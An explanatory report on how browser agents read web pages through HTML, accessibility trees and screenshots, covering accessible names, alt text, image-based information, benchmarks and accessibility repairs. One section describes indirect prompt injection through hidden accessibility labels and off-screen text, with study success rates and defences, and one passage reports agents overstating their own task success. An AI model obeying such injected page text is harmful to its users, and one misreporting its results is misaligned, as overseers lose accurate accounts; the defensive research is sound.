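Researchers have argued for several years over whether agents should perceive pages through text or images. WebArena, a 2023 benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, belongs to the text-based research, in which agents read HTML or accessibility trees. VisualWebArena followed in 2024 with tasks that required agents to understand images. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, a 2024 paper from the SeeAct project, tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images. The model could often describe the right action from a screenshot but had trouble with grounding, which means matching the action to the right element on the page.

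The April 2026 comparison in *Read More, Think More* is the most direct recent test of observation types. The researchers ran 330 WorkArena tasks with each type, and stronger and weaker models gave opposite results:

| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large reasoning budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
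| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 46.4% | 27.6% | No image input |

In this experiment, HTML gave the stronger models information that the tree had removed, including layout details such as which element lay on top of another, and these models made fewer clicks that an overlapping element blocked. The smaller gpt-oss-20b struggled with the longer text and more often named elements that did not exist. The benefit also depended on the task. Filtering lists accounted for 11.8 of the 14.6 percentage points that Claude gained from HTML, while several models did worse with HTML when filling in forms or ordering from a catalogue.

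These results come from one business platform, the models are no longer the newest, and the comparison had no screenshot-only condition. Still, they show that a shorter observation can greatly reduce a capable agent's performance. *OS-Omni* (November 2026), a benchmark that covers desktop and mobile programs as well as websites, uses screenshots alone for its main results because they are available everywhere, whereas many applications do not expose clean labels.

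### Does appearance change what an agent chooses?

Styling is part of the input for an agent that works from screenshots, so it can influence the agent's decisions as well as its clicks. In January 2026, Yu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, using saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR. On each page, they used CSS to change the appearance of the first item in the list, such as a laptop or hotel, without changing its content. They made 48 variants in eight families: background colour, text colour, typeface, font size, position, card size (a card is the box that holds an item's picture and text), sharpness and order.

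Four agents then scrolled through screenshots of the pages and clicked the item they preferred. Three used small open models (UI-TARS 7B, GLM-4.1v-9B and Qwen3-VL-8B), and the fourth was OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent. The researchers ran each variant 50 times and counted how often the agent clicked the altered item.

Contrasting backgrounds raised the click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average, and larger cards also attracted more clicks. Position sometimes mattered more. OpenAI's agent chose an item in 36.4% of trials when it was in its original form, 49.6% when it had an orange background, and only 5.5% when it was in a sidebar. Blurring a whole card sharply reduced clicks, but blurring only its picture usually made little difference, which suggests that the agents relied on the card's text.

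Typeface, text colour and image sharpness had little effect on average, with some exceptions. UI-TARS chose the item in 25.6% of trials originally and in 40.9% with 24-pixel text. Qwen3-VL's rate fell from 32% to 6% when the researchers slightly blurred the picture. The target was always the first item on the page, so the researchers could only move it to a later position. Three of the four models were small, and larger models may be less affected by these changes. An agent that received only the accessibility tree would have no direct information about the colours or card sizes.

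## What goes wrong when images and controls have missing or false labels?

An agent that reads the accessibility tree chooses between controls mostly by their accessible names. When a name is missing, the agent has to use other evidence to infer what the control does. A false name can be worse, because it gives the agent no reason to look for other evidence. Both problems result from how browsers choose names.

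### How a browser computes a name

The procedure in W3C's name specification starts from one element and returns a single string of text. The browser tries several sources in a fixed order and stops at the first that supplies any text. Leaving out some special cases, the order is:

1. `aria-labelledby`, an attribute that points to other elements on the page. The browser joins their text in the order the developer listed them.
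2. `aria-label`, an attribute that contains the name itself.
3. HTML's own labels, such as an image's alt text or the `<label>` element of a form field.
4. The text inside the element, including any text that the style sheet adds before or after it.
5. A tooltip, usually from the `title` attribute.

An element's role affects how it gets its name. Buttons and links can take a name from the text inside them, but a text field can't. Some roles can't have a name at all, including the generic container under ARIA 1.2, so adding `aria-label` to the clinic's date picker wouldn't properly repair it unless the developer also gave it a role such as button. W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* (2022) adapts the naming procedure to HTML's own elements.

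A control can also lose its name without anyone editing the control itself. Suppose a button takes its name from a nearby heading through `aria-labelledby`, and a redesign removes the heading. The browser then tries the other possible sources for a name, but it may find no text in any of them, leaving the button unnamed.

The clinic's icon button gets to the end of the list immediately:

```html
<button class="calendar-icon" onclick="showFreeSlots()"></button>
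```

The button has neither ARIA attribute, and no `<label>` element refers to it. It has no text between its tags and no `title`, and its background icon adds no text. The class name and the name of the script function would both help identify the button, but the procedure ignores them. It therefore returns an empty string, which appears as `button ''` in the clinic's tree. The W3C glossary entry *Accessible Name* explains that every element has an accessible name, even if that name is empty, so the agent's software receives a valid value and no error.

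Writing "Show free appointments" inside the button would fix this for everyone. If the design has no room for words, `aria-label="Show free appointments"` gives the button the same name without changing how it looks. Some icons give a button a name, but a useless one. If the developer had drawn the calendar as a character from an icon font, the browser could include that character in the name, although it usually means nothing outside the font. A checking tool that looks only for empty names might then pass the button.

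### What an agent does with a nameless button

An agent may skip the button, and it will if its software finds controls by searching for their names. wshoffner.dev's *i let an ai agent use my browser tool unsupervised* describes a similar failure in Charlotte, a tool that searches the accessibility tree. The agent searched for content that was on the page, but Charlotte returned an empty list because the elements had no semantic role. The developer added a second kind of search that looks in the DOM and marks its results with a prefix, so the agent can tell where they came from. The clinic's button does have a role, so a search for all buttons would find it, but a search for "appointments" would not.

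An agent can also guess what a control does from nearby text. The clinic's button comes just after the words "Choose a date", so a model might infer that it opens the calendar. It actually opens a list of free appointments, but the guess is close enough to be useful. An agent that receives the HTML can make a better guess from the function name `showFreeSlots`, which nearly describes what the button does. Many sites automatically shorten such names to make their files smaller, which removes this clue.

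Trying the button is reasonable when a mistake does no harm. At the clinic, the agent would press it, read the list that opens and continue. But suppose the clinic also has a page of existing bookings, with three icon buttons beside each one for moving, printing and cancelling it. All three appear to a tree agent as `button ''`, and pressing the wrong one could lose the patient's appointment.

A screenshot would usually show which control is which, if the agent can use both the visual and the semantic interaction that Google describes in web.dev's *Introduction to agents*. This takes an extra step, and the agent must first recognise that the missing label matters. The icon may also be ambiguous, since a calendar can mean "choose a date" on one site and "add this to my calendar" on another. Little measured evidence shows which of these responses agents choose, and the choice probably depends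 as much on the harness as on the model.

When a form field has no label, some screen readers also guess, and may read out the text next to it as though it were the label. This often works when a form has one field per line, but in a form with several columns the nearest text may belong to a different field. A language model may guess better because it can use more evidence, such as the names of the other fields and the user's task. But a person using a screen reader hears the guess and can check it before typing, whereas an agent acts on its guess and its user may see only the result.

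### Missing and empty alt text

For images, an empty label and a missing label mean different things:

```html
<img src="img_0417.jpg">
<img src="img_0417.jpg" alt="">
```

The image in the first line has no alt text. It keeps its role but gets an empty name, unless it has another source for the name, such as a tooltip. In the second line, the empty `alt` marks the image as decorative, so the browser treats it as presentational and it normally disappears from an agent's text version of the tree.

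*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reproduces a tree from a forum page in which an unnamed image appears as `image ''`, among links with names such as "Home" and "Log in". The tree also contains `main ''` and `article ''`, which are parts of the page's structure and don't need names, so an agent can't treat every empty name as a fault.

When the image of the clinic's opening hours has no alt text, the accessibility tree omits the hours but still lists the image. An agent that finds `image ''` under the heading "Opening hours" has a reason to take a screenshot. If the developer adds `alt=""` just to clear a checking tool's warning, the image disappears from the tree and the heading "Prices" directly follows "Opening hours". The clinic then seems to have left out its hours, and the agent has less reason to look further. The right fix is to put the hours in the alt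 text or, better still, in ordinary text on the page.

The correct choice also depends on what surrounds the image:

```html
<a href="/book"><img src="calendar.png" alt=""></a>
```

This link contains only an image with an empty `alt`, so the link has no name. If it also contained the words "Book an appointment", the empty `alt` would be correct, because a description of the calendar would only add clutter.

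### Labels that contradict the visible words

Because `aria-label` comes before an element's own text in the procedure, it replaces that text:

```html
<button aria-label="Cancel">Save</button>
```

A sighted visitor sees a Save button. The accessibility tree contains `button 'Cancel'`, and a screen reader announces a Cancel button.

The rule is useful because it lets a page with ten "Read more" links give each a fuller name, such as "Read more about flu vaccinations". WCAG criterion 2.5.3 requires the name to include the visible words, partly because people who control a computer by voice say the words they see. False labels can easily arise by accident. A developer might copy a button and change its text but forget its `aria-label`, or a script might change "Play" to "Pause" and leave the old label in place. Anyone who tests the page only by looking at it will miss the mistake.

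*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) reports a test of this fault. Zecchini is the research and development director of Merj, a web consultancy. Merj began the work in November 2025 and published it on 29 September 2026. It ran 100 purpose-built tests and then moved to live pages, using several models and repeating the runs. Merj set each task and started the session but let the agent choose its own steps. It then recorded what the agent did, whether the intended change happened and where the sequence failed.

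In one test, Merj put misleading ARIA labels on two buttons and told agents to save a document. One agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 of its runs. This is unlikely to be chance, because an agent that made the mistake less than about 89% of the time would have less than a one in 20 chance of making it in every run. The agent probably relied on the accessible names and chose the button whose name matched its task. A blind person using a screen reader would probably have done the same. An agent working only from screenshots would not have received the false labels.

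The figure counts only first clicks, so it doesn't show how often the agent noticed the mistake and went on to save the document. Merj also made the labels misleading on purpose, so the test shows how strongly a false label can steer an agent but doesn't measure how many sites have one. Zecchini says all the results are specific to particular versions, since an agent may now pass a test it failed in December, and a new model may fail in a new way.

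Site owners may not find out about such failures. A person who can't save a document might complain, but an agent usually gives up or tries something else without telling the site. In Zecchini's example, an agent retries a form eleven times and looks like one unusually persistent person in the site's visitor statistics. Merj has an interest in this argument because it is promoting its own monitoring method, but ordinary visitor statistics don't record which button an agent meant to press.

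Zecchini also concludes that a large share of browser agents' failures comes from defects in structure, naming, state and feedback that accessibility work already addresses. The Cancel test supports this conclusion for naming defects. To show that repairs raise success rates, researchers would need to test the same sites before and after the repairs.

### Labels written to deceive

A dishonest site could deliberately mislabel its buttons or use labels to give the agent instructions. A language model receives the user's request and the page's text together, with no reliable boundary between instructions to follow and material to read. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content that the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's request. Any text on a page can carry such instructions, but a person watching the screen won't see them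 if they are in accessible names or other text outside the visible page.

Software can't solve this by discarding everything invisible, because honest developers also write invisible text for people who can't see the page. The forum tree mentioned above begins with a "Jump to main content" link. Many sites hide such links until a keyboard user reaches them.

Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, measured the risk on Android phones, which have an accessibility tree of their own. They built an app that displayed harmless text and put an extra instruction only in the tree. The user's request was to read and summarise what was visible. The hidden instruction told the agent to open the phone's settings, find the software build number and report it, which is harmless but easy to detect. The researchers tested two agent programs, each with two openly available models:

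| Agent program | Model | Trials | Carried out the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | Gemma4:31B | 20 | 95% |
| MobileRun | Qwen3.6:35B | 20 | 65% |
| Mobile-Use | Gemma4:31B | 5 | 80% |
| Mobile-Use | Qwen3.6:35B | 5 | 40% |

In the last row, the agent took at least one step towards the hidden goal in four of the five trials but finished only two. Giving the agent a screenshot as well as the tree made little difference. In MobileRun with Gemma, the attack succeeded in nine of ten trials without screenshots and all ten with them. With Qwen, it succeeded in seven without and six with. The instruction didn't appear in the screenshots, but the agents mostly didn't treat this as a warning.

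In MobileRun, a visible instruction in a web page's terms and conditions succeeded in 95% of trials with Gemma and 60% with Qwen, about as often as a hidden one. Hiding the text therefore concealed the attack from the user but did not clearly make it more likely to succeed. There were few trials, and settings left over from one may have affected the next. Larger commercial models may also resist such instructions better.

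In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) attacked an agent that used the small model Llama-3.1-8B to read web accessibility trees. On each of five sites, their injected text triggered the action they had chosen for at least 83% of 200 user instructions. They had tuned the text to that model, and it failed on two others.

Instructions that people have already put on websites are much less effective. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers. They confirmed about 15,400 injected instructions, 87% of them invisible to people. Some were in alt attributes, but just over half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page and which aren't in the accessibility tree. Site owners seem to have written many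 of the instructions to keep AI systems away from their content or to identify bots, rather than to attack users.

The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions. The models obeyed in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received a structured snapshot from Playwright. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the snapshot preserves clues about an instruction's place on the page, whereas plain text makes it look like any other sentence. So a search agent that fetches plain text may be more exposed to hidden instructions than a browser agent that reads a structured snapshot. However, the models in this test only wrote summaries and could not click anything.

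The gap between 1.1% and 95% partly reflects how much effort the attacker makes. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents, using injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real pages. The injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks when left unchanged, and in 31% to 95%, depending on the model, when an automated attacker could revise each one in response to the agent's behaviour. These rates cover injections in general, not only those in the accessibility tree.

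### Keeping page text from giving orders

One defence is to ask a model whether a page contains an injection before the agent uses the page. When Chen and colleagues tested this on accessibility trees, GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate general-purpose model but wrongly flagged 13.8% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4.8% but missed more attacks. A small detector that the researchers trained for the task did slightly better overall than GPT-6 Astra and wrongly flagged 5.8%. A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while doing a task, the same model had flagged that injection in a separate test.

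The main alternative is for the agent's software to keep instructions separate from page text, so that safety depends less on the model's judgement. Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend recording where each piece of interface text came from, treating it as data, and checking every action against the user's original request before taking it. If the user had asked for a summary of an app, for example, opening the phone's settings would fail that check. They have not yet tested these measures across their benchmark.

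*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes a defence that replaces untrusted parts of the accessibility tree with variables, so that the tree the agent receives doesn't contain the hostile words. *SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and limits what it can influence. It describes most current defences as probabilistic, meaning that they make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. It also identifies a gap in an earlier defence, which restricted the requests an agent could make but didn't track what had influenced them. If a user asked for an appointment at a clinic, for example, that defence would allow the agent to book the most expensive doctor, even if a hostile label had prompted the choice.

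Accessible names make it harder to separate trusted text from untrusted text, because an agent has to read them to use the page. On a forum, the software might trust the site's own buttons and hide visitors' posts from the agent, but this doesn't help when the site's owner is the attacker.

*The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) proposes a browser filter that compares what the user sees with what the agent reads and blocks content that isn't meaningfully visible. Applied strictly to labels, the filter would also block `aria-label="Show free appointments"`, the repair to the clinic's icon button, because the label isn't visible on the page. It would need another way to tell helpful labels from hostile ones. The comparison would still help with false labels like those in Merj's test. A one-word name such as "Cancel" contains no instruction for an injection detector to find, but comparing it with the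 visible word "Save" would reveal the mismatch.

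## Why is information inside images hard to find, even for models that can see?

Most current models accept images, and many could read the opening hours in a sharp photo of the clinic's door notice, but three things have to happen first. The agent has to find the page, which is harder if the search engine hasn't indexed the words on the notice. The software that extracts the page's text has to keep the image, or at least its address. The agent then has to decide to open the image.

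The chance of a correct answer is the product of four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(answer) = P(page found) × P(image kept) × P(image opened) × P(image read correctly)

If each chance were 80%, a figure invented for illustration, the agent would succeed 41% of the time. A model that read every image perfectly would raise this to 51%. The formula leaves out other ways to find the answer, such as a local directory that lists the clinic's hours.

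### From the search to the answer

If a user asks for the clinic's Saturday hours by name, a search engine can probably find the page from its address or from links on other sites. The page is harder to find for a user who asks which nearby clinics open on Saturday afternoons, because the word "Saturday" appears only in the photo. The search engine could add the word to its index by running optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into characters. Searching for images instead of pages may not help much, since the file name `img_0417.jpg` doesn't describe what the photo shows.

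When the agent fetches the page, the extraction software may drop the photo or keep only its address. To use the address, the agent needs a tool that can open pictures. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that failed at this point. An agent using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to check 30 architectural drawings in the Library of Congress and say which showed a complete outside wall of a building. It found the identifiers of all 30 sheets, but its page reader returned the image files as binary data that it couldn't view. An image search then returned a mix of drawings, photographs and commercial reproductions. The agent classified two sheets and reported that it could not verify the other 28. The test allowed only 20 images per task, so the agent could not have viewed all the sheets one at a time.

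An agent may have a tool for reading images and still not use it. A web page can contain dozens of images, most of them logos, icons and decoration, and opening each one takes time and tokens. The heading above the clinic's photo is a clue that the photo is worth opening, unless an empty `alt` has hidden the image from the agent. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) uses the term "modality shortcut" for an answer that an agent gives without making enough use of an image. The agent may never call an image tool, or it may describe the image superficially and then rely on the question's wording or on what the model learned in training. The term covers images that come with the user's question, and an agent could probably overlook a photo halfway down a web page even more easily.

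Finally, the model has to read the photo, which may have been taken at an angle or with a reflection across the glass. Many tools also shrink pictures before passing them to the model. Wu and colleagues' tools limit the longest side to 1,536 pixels. In a phone photo 4,000 pixels wide, letters 40 pixels high would shrink to about 15 pixels. The model must also connect the right parts of the notice. If a line at the bottom says that the clinic opens only on the first Saturday of the month, a model that correctly reads "Sat 9–1" can still give the wrong answer.

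Repairs differ in how many of these steps they cover:

| Repair | Finding the page | Surviving extraction | Opening the image | Reading the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text: "Notice on our door" | Little help | Keeps the description, if the tool keeps alt text | Some help | No help |
| Alt text with the full hours | Helps if the search engine indexes alt text | Keeps the hours, if the tool keeps alt text | No longer needed | No longer needed |
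| Visible caption with the full hours | Helps | Keeps the hours | No longer needed | No longer needed |
| OCR by the agent's own tools | No help | Helps only if the tool can get the image | Helps if it runs automatically | Depends on the photo |

A visible caption is the most reliable of these because it is ordinary text. But it is a second copy of the hours that somebody has to keep up to date. If the clinic replaces the photo in January and forgets the caption, an agent that reads text will give last year's hours and have no reason to open the image. Posting the hours only as text avoids this.

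### Scanned documents, charts and maps

The clinic's hours fit into one sentence, but many images hold far more text. A scanned PDF is a series of photographs of pages, so a tool that extracts text from it may return nothing. The publisher can run OCR and store the result as an invisible text layer behind each page, which lets search engines index the document and fetch tools extract its text. The layer may still contain errors, such as a 7 in place of a 1, or a price in the row for a different treatment. Many PDFs contain real text from the start and don't have these problems.

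Short alt text can describe a chart's subject and main trend, but it can't include all the data. A line chart of monthly waiting times at five clinics over five years contains 300 values. Unless the designer has printed the numbers, a model reading the chart has to estimate each value from the height of a line. A table beside the chart, or a link to the data, gives an agent the exact figures. With infographics, OCR may capture all the words and numbers but lose the arrows, colours and positions that connect a number to its label.

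Maps are harder to replace with text because they can answer so many questions. A list of addresses would help someone find a clinic, but it wouldn't show which entrance is on the same side of the river as the station. Map labels can also mislead a text search. In another of the runs that Wu and colleagues describe, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to identify a piece of an old American topographic map. It searched for the names of a canyon and a gravel pit, and found a page about a map in Washington State that mentioned both. The agent treated this as an exact match without comparing the two maps. A canyon in Arizona later came up in an official list, but the agent kept searching in Washington and gave a wrong answer.

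Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperBrowseComp*, report results for several kinds of evidence. Their October 2026 benchmark has 423 questions in 13 languages, and about 64% require something other than plain text. The table shows accuracy for two models with their makers' own web search:

| Evidence | Questions | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages only | 41 | 43.9% | 29.3% |
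| Tables | 43 | 39.5% | 23.3% |
| PDFs, books and scans | 126 | 29.4% | 14.3% |
| Graphs | 8 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Maps | 41 | 17.1% | 22.0% |
| Images | 78 | 16.7% | 10.3% |

Both models did much worse on images than on web pages alone. The table isn't enough to tell why, because its rows cover different but overlapping sets of questions. The PDF row mixes scans with documents that contain selectable text, and eight questions are too few to conclude much about graphs. Aji and colleagues warn that these patterns don't separate failures to find a source from failures to open it, interpret it or reason about it.

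One of the German questions shows how these failures can combine. It begins with a YouTube video in which someone drives through a town in a truck-driving game and comments on a speed-limit sign. The agent has to find that moment, identify the real street, notice a bank nearby and open the bank's remuneration report for 2010. It must then name the continuing business with the second-highest operating profit. An agent could read charts and photos perfectly and still fail because it never found the video.

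### Banners that agents ignored

Some images, such as banner advertisements on news sites, are also meant to be clicked. For *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a working copy of the website of the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, an Austrian newspaper, and filled it with advertisements. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash through Browser Use, an open-source program that relies mainly on the DOM. Each model made ten attempts at each of ten tasks, which included subscribing, looking for discount codes and summarising sports news. They also tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked from screenshots.

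In the subscription tasks, no agent clicked the banners at the sides of the page. The agents used a strip at the bottom labelled "Order Now" or the "Subscribe" link in the header. The researchers then removed the strip and drew the words "Order Now" into the banner images. All four agents still ignored the banners in all ten runs. Replacing the words with a full sentence inviting the reader to click made no difference.

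The researchers next changed the markup around the images. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which each model clicked a side banner:

| Banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Order Now" drawn into the image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real HTML button on top of the image | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Ordinary text positioned off the screen | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| ARIA label or description | 0 | 4 | 10 |
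| Screen-reader text with `aria-hidden` | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Invented attribute, `data-llm-description` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Off-screen text worked best, while the effect of ARIA attributes depended heavily on the model. The `aria-hidden` row shows that Browser Use did not rely only on the accessibility tree, which omits such text. The invented attribute had no effect, so a site owner can't assume agents will read a field just because its name is addressed to them. Nitu and colleagues list descriptive alt text among the markup that made advertisements clickable, but report no separate results for it.

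These clicks are weak evidence about whether the agents could read the banners. The header still had a "Subscribe" link, and an agent could read an advertisement and reasonably prefer the link. Operator ignored the HTML button as well as the words in the image. In another test, it moved through rotating advertisements and retrieved a coupon code from the correct slide in every trial. Since Operator worked from screenshots, it must have read the code from the screen, so it probably chose to ignore the banners.

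Moving images caused clearer failures. The researchers made a 12-second video that showed a coupon code for about two seconds. Only GPT-4o found the code, in one run out of ten, because it happened to stay on the page long enough. Operator failed every time because no single frame showed both the shop's name and the code. When the researchers added a hidden text version, the DOM-based agents used it and ignored the video.

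All of these models are old now, and the study has only ten runs for each variant, so its click rates aren't reliable estimates for current agents. Newer research has mostly tested instead whether agents can find and use facts in images when a task requires them.

### Benchmarks that put the evidence in images

*BrowseComp-V³*, published in February 2026, contains 300 questions that mix text and images. At the easiest level, an agent must connect words with one part of an image. At the next level it must combine several parts, and at the hardest it must compare different images. The researchers divided each question into smaller goals to give credit for partial progress. People with PhD-level expertise, using a normal browser for up to 30 minutes per question, answered 68% of them.

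GPT-5.2 answered 6% of the questions without tools and 36% with the researchers' agent program, OmniSeeker. OmniSeeker can search for text and images, visit pages, crop pictures and run a reverse image search, which looks for pictures similar to a given one. Because the researchers added all the tools together, it's unclear how much of the 30-point gain came from the visual ones. GPT-5.2 also completed 58% of the smaller goals, so it often found part of the answer without finishing.

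Across the four models examined, most errors came from failing to locate the relevant part of an image or misperceiving it. The closed commercial models made fewer of these mistakes and were limited mainly by long-term planning. The total score therefore doesn't measure image reading alone, though the error analysis at least separates it from planning.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *VisBrowse-Bench*, came closer in March by adding the tools in stages. Each of their 169 questions comes with at least one image and requires at least two pieces of visual evidence. Experts checked that a text description could not replace that evidence. All the models received the question's images, but only the last column of this table includes tools for finding and cropping more:

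| Model | No tools | Text search and page visits | Image tools as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.2% | 42.6% | 47.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.3% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 23.7% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.0% | 23.7% | 18.3% |

Image tools nearly doubled Kimi-K2.5's score but added only about eight correct answers for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with the tools, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its incorrect use of image search.

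Part of the difference comes from how often the models used image search. Text searches made up 73% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's tool calls and image searches only 9%, while Claude Opus 4.6 divided its calls much more evenly among the five tools. Frequent image search did not guarantee accuracy, though. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B used it for 43% of its calls and answered only 14% of the questions correctly.

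The scores without image tools also suggest that the visual evidence was less essential than the researchers intended. In one successful example, Claude Opus 4.6 received a poster for *Iron Man* and a question about an actor in a lakeside scene from another film. Before its first web search, the model cropped the poster, recognised Robert Downey Jr., identified the second film as *Oppenheimer* and recalled who had played Einstein in it. A correct answer to such a question may depend more on the model's memory than on any image it finds online.

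The best score on HyperBrowseComp, 31.7% by Gemini 3.7 Flash, is lower than the best score on either of these benchmarks. But its questions are also hard for people. On a sample of 30, native speakers answered 15 correctly and Gemini 13. To reduce the role of memory, Aji and colleagues tested the questions on seven models without internet access and removed 77 whose answers seemed too easy to recall or guess. The questions often don't specify the type of evidence needed, so the agent has to work out that it needs a photograph or a scan.

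Gemini 3.7 Flash's score fell to 17.7% when it ran in OWL, a program in which several agents share the work and can inspect screenshots, images, PDFs and videos. OWL replaced the whole search system, and 93 of its 423 runs ended in technical failures, so the drop doesn't show that visual tools are harmful. Even among the completed runs, only 22.7% of the answers were correct. OWL made 11,486 tool calls. Not counting visits to pages in a visual browser, just 77 of them asked about an image or converted one to text.

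The most recent of these benchmarks, Wu and colleagues' VisSearch-Bench (November 2026), contains 204 tasks that require agents to connect details across several images and searches. The best agent, using Kimi K3, completed 26.5% of them, and one using GPT-5.5 completed 25.5%. Without tools, no model exceeded 6.4%. The tasks are hard and specially written, so the scores don't measure how often agents fail on everyday photos. They also don't show how well the strongest models of autumn 2026 would do, because none of the four benchmark papers tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

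Wu and colleagues also compared three conditions, which helps to separate finding an image from seeing it. In the first, agents could search for text and read pages. In the second, they could also search for images but received only a general description of each one, which the same model wrote in a separate call. In the third, the full condition, agents could view and crop the images themselves. All three conditions included the images supplied with the question.

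| Model | Text only | Image descriptions | Direct viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5.9% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 8.3% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.3% | 19.1% | 22.5% |

Written descriptions gave DeepSeek about two-thirds of the improvement it got from viewing images directly rather than working from text alone. Some of that gain came from being able to search for images at all, rather than from the descriptions themselves. Comparing descriptions with direct viewing is a cleaner test because the agents could find images in both conditions. However, only the full condition allowed cropping, and the researchers ran each task once.

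The totals also combine gains and losses. With descriptions, DeepSeek failed 20 tasks that it had solved when it could view the images, but solved 13 that it had failed. Wu and colleagues suggest that a description can make image information easier to organise but leave out details that matter for a comparison. Alt text has the same limitation, because its writer has to choose what to describe without knowing what the user will ask.

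## Do agents succeed more often on accessible pages?

Merj's test showed that a false label can send an agent to the wrong button, but it didn't measure how many more tasks agents would finish if someone repaired a whole site. That takes a before-and-after comparison, and researchers have published few. The reported effects range from about four to 65 percentage points, largely because the tests changed different things.

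### What a fair test needs

Suppose a researcher makes two copies of the clinic's website that look the same and contain the same visible text. In the second copy, the date picker has a button role and works from the keyboard, and the icon button has the name "Show free appointments". Agents attempt the same bookings on each copy. If more bookings succeed on the second, the markup is the likely cause. If the researcher had also typed the opening hours under the photo, the added visible text could explain the better result instead.

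Agents that work only from screenshots provide a useful check. They don't receive roles or accessible names, so repairing these should leave their results unchanged. If they improve anyway, something else has changed, such as the page's appearance or the server's speed. The researcher can subtract that improvement:

markup effect = (tree agent after − tree agent before) − (screenshot agent after − screenshot agent before)

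In a hypothetical example, if accessible pages raise the success rate of an agent that reads the accessibility tree from 50% to 80%, and that of a screenshot agent from 70% to 75%, the gains are 30 and 5 points, so the markup effect is 25 points. Averaging the gains would give 17.5 points and hide the difference. Kulikowski and More note that many current agents combine markup with screenshots, so researchers would have to switch off some inputs or report mixed agents as a separate group.

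The test also needs several agents and many runs, because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. By the usual statistical conventions, a researcher needs roughly 390 runs on each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%. Ten runs on each would usually be enough to detect a rise from 31% to 96%.

Finally, a test shouldn't rely on the agent's own report of whether it succeeded. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, used scripts to check the state of the page after each action, then compared the results with the agents' reports. Agents overestimated their success even on clean sites. When the researchers changed how clicking worked, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

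### AudioEye's 65 points

The largest published gain comes from a September 2026 study by AudioEye, a company that sells accessibility software and services. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (2026), from the newsletter A11y explained, summarises the study, which covered 1,560 task attempts on six websites. On the site with the most accessibility issues, agents completed 31% of tasks before repairs and 96% afterwards.

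AudioEye's headline instead advertises a drop of up to 68%. Both figures describe the same result:

- The gain in percentage points is 96 − 31 = 65.
- The relative drop, taking the repaired site as the starting point, is 65 ÷ 96, or about 68%.

The 68% is a relative drop, and the drop in percentage points is slightly smaller. More importantly, "up to" means that no other site had a larger relative drop. If repairs made no difference on the other five sites, the average gain across all six would be only about 11 percentage points. The newsletter gives no results for those five sites and doesn't identify the agents or the repairs, so it is unclear whether AudioEye changed only markup and whether any of the agents worked from screenshots.

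Chance probably doesn't explain the gain on the worst site. If AudioEye split its attempts evenly between sites and versions, it made 130 on each version of each site, far more than it needed to detect a change of this size.

The size of the gain is also plausible, because a task fails if any necessary step fails. If every task has ten steps with the same chance of success, raising that chance from 89% to 99.6% raises the completion rate from 31% to 96%. Repairing one control that many tasks share, such as a checkout button, could account for much of the rise.

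AudioEye has a commercial interest in finding a large effect. In its conference slides, *AI for Accessibility and Scale* (2026), the company says that its automated tools instantly resolve about half of the issues they detect and that human experts review high-risk ones. A vendor can honestly get an impressive result by choosing sites with serious faults and tasks affected by them. An independent group would need to repeat the study on sites it had chosen without knowing how agents would perform.

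### A11y-CUA tested a different question

The A11y-CUA study didn't compare accessible and inaccessible websites, but people also cite it as evidence that inaccessible websites cause agents to fail. Mike Barton, AudioEye's vice-president of corporate communication and content marketing, does so in an article on the developer site SitePoint.

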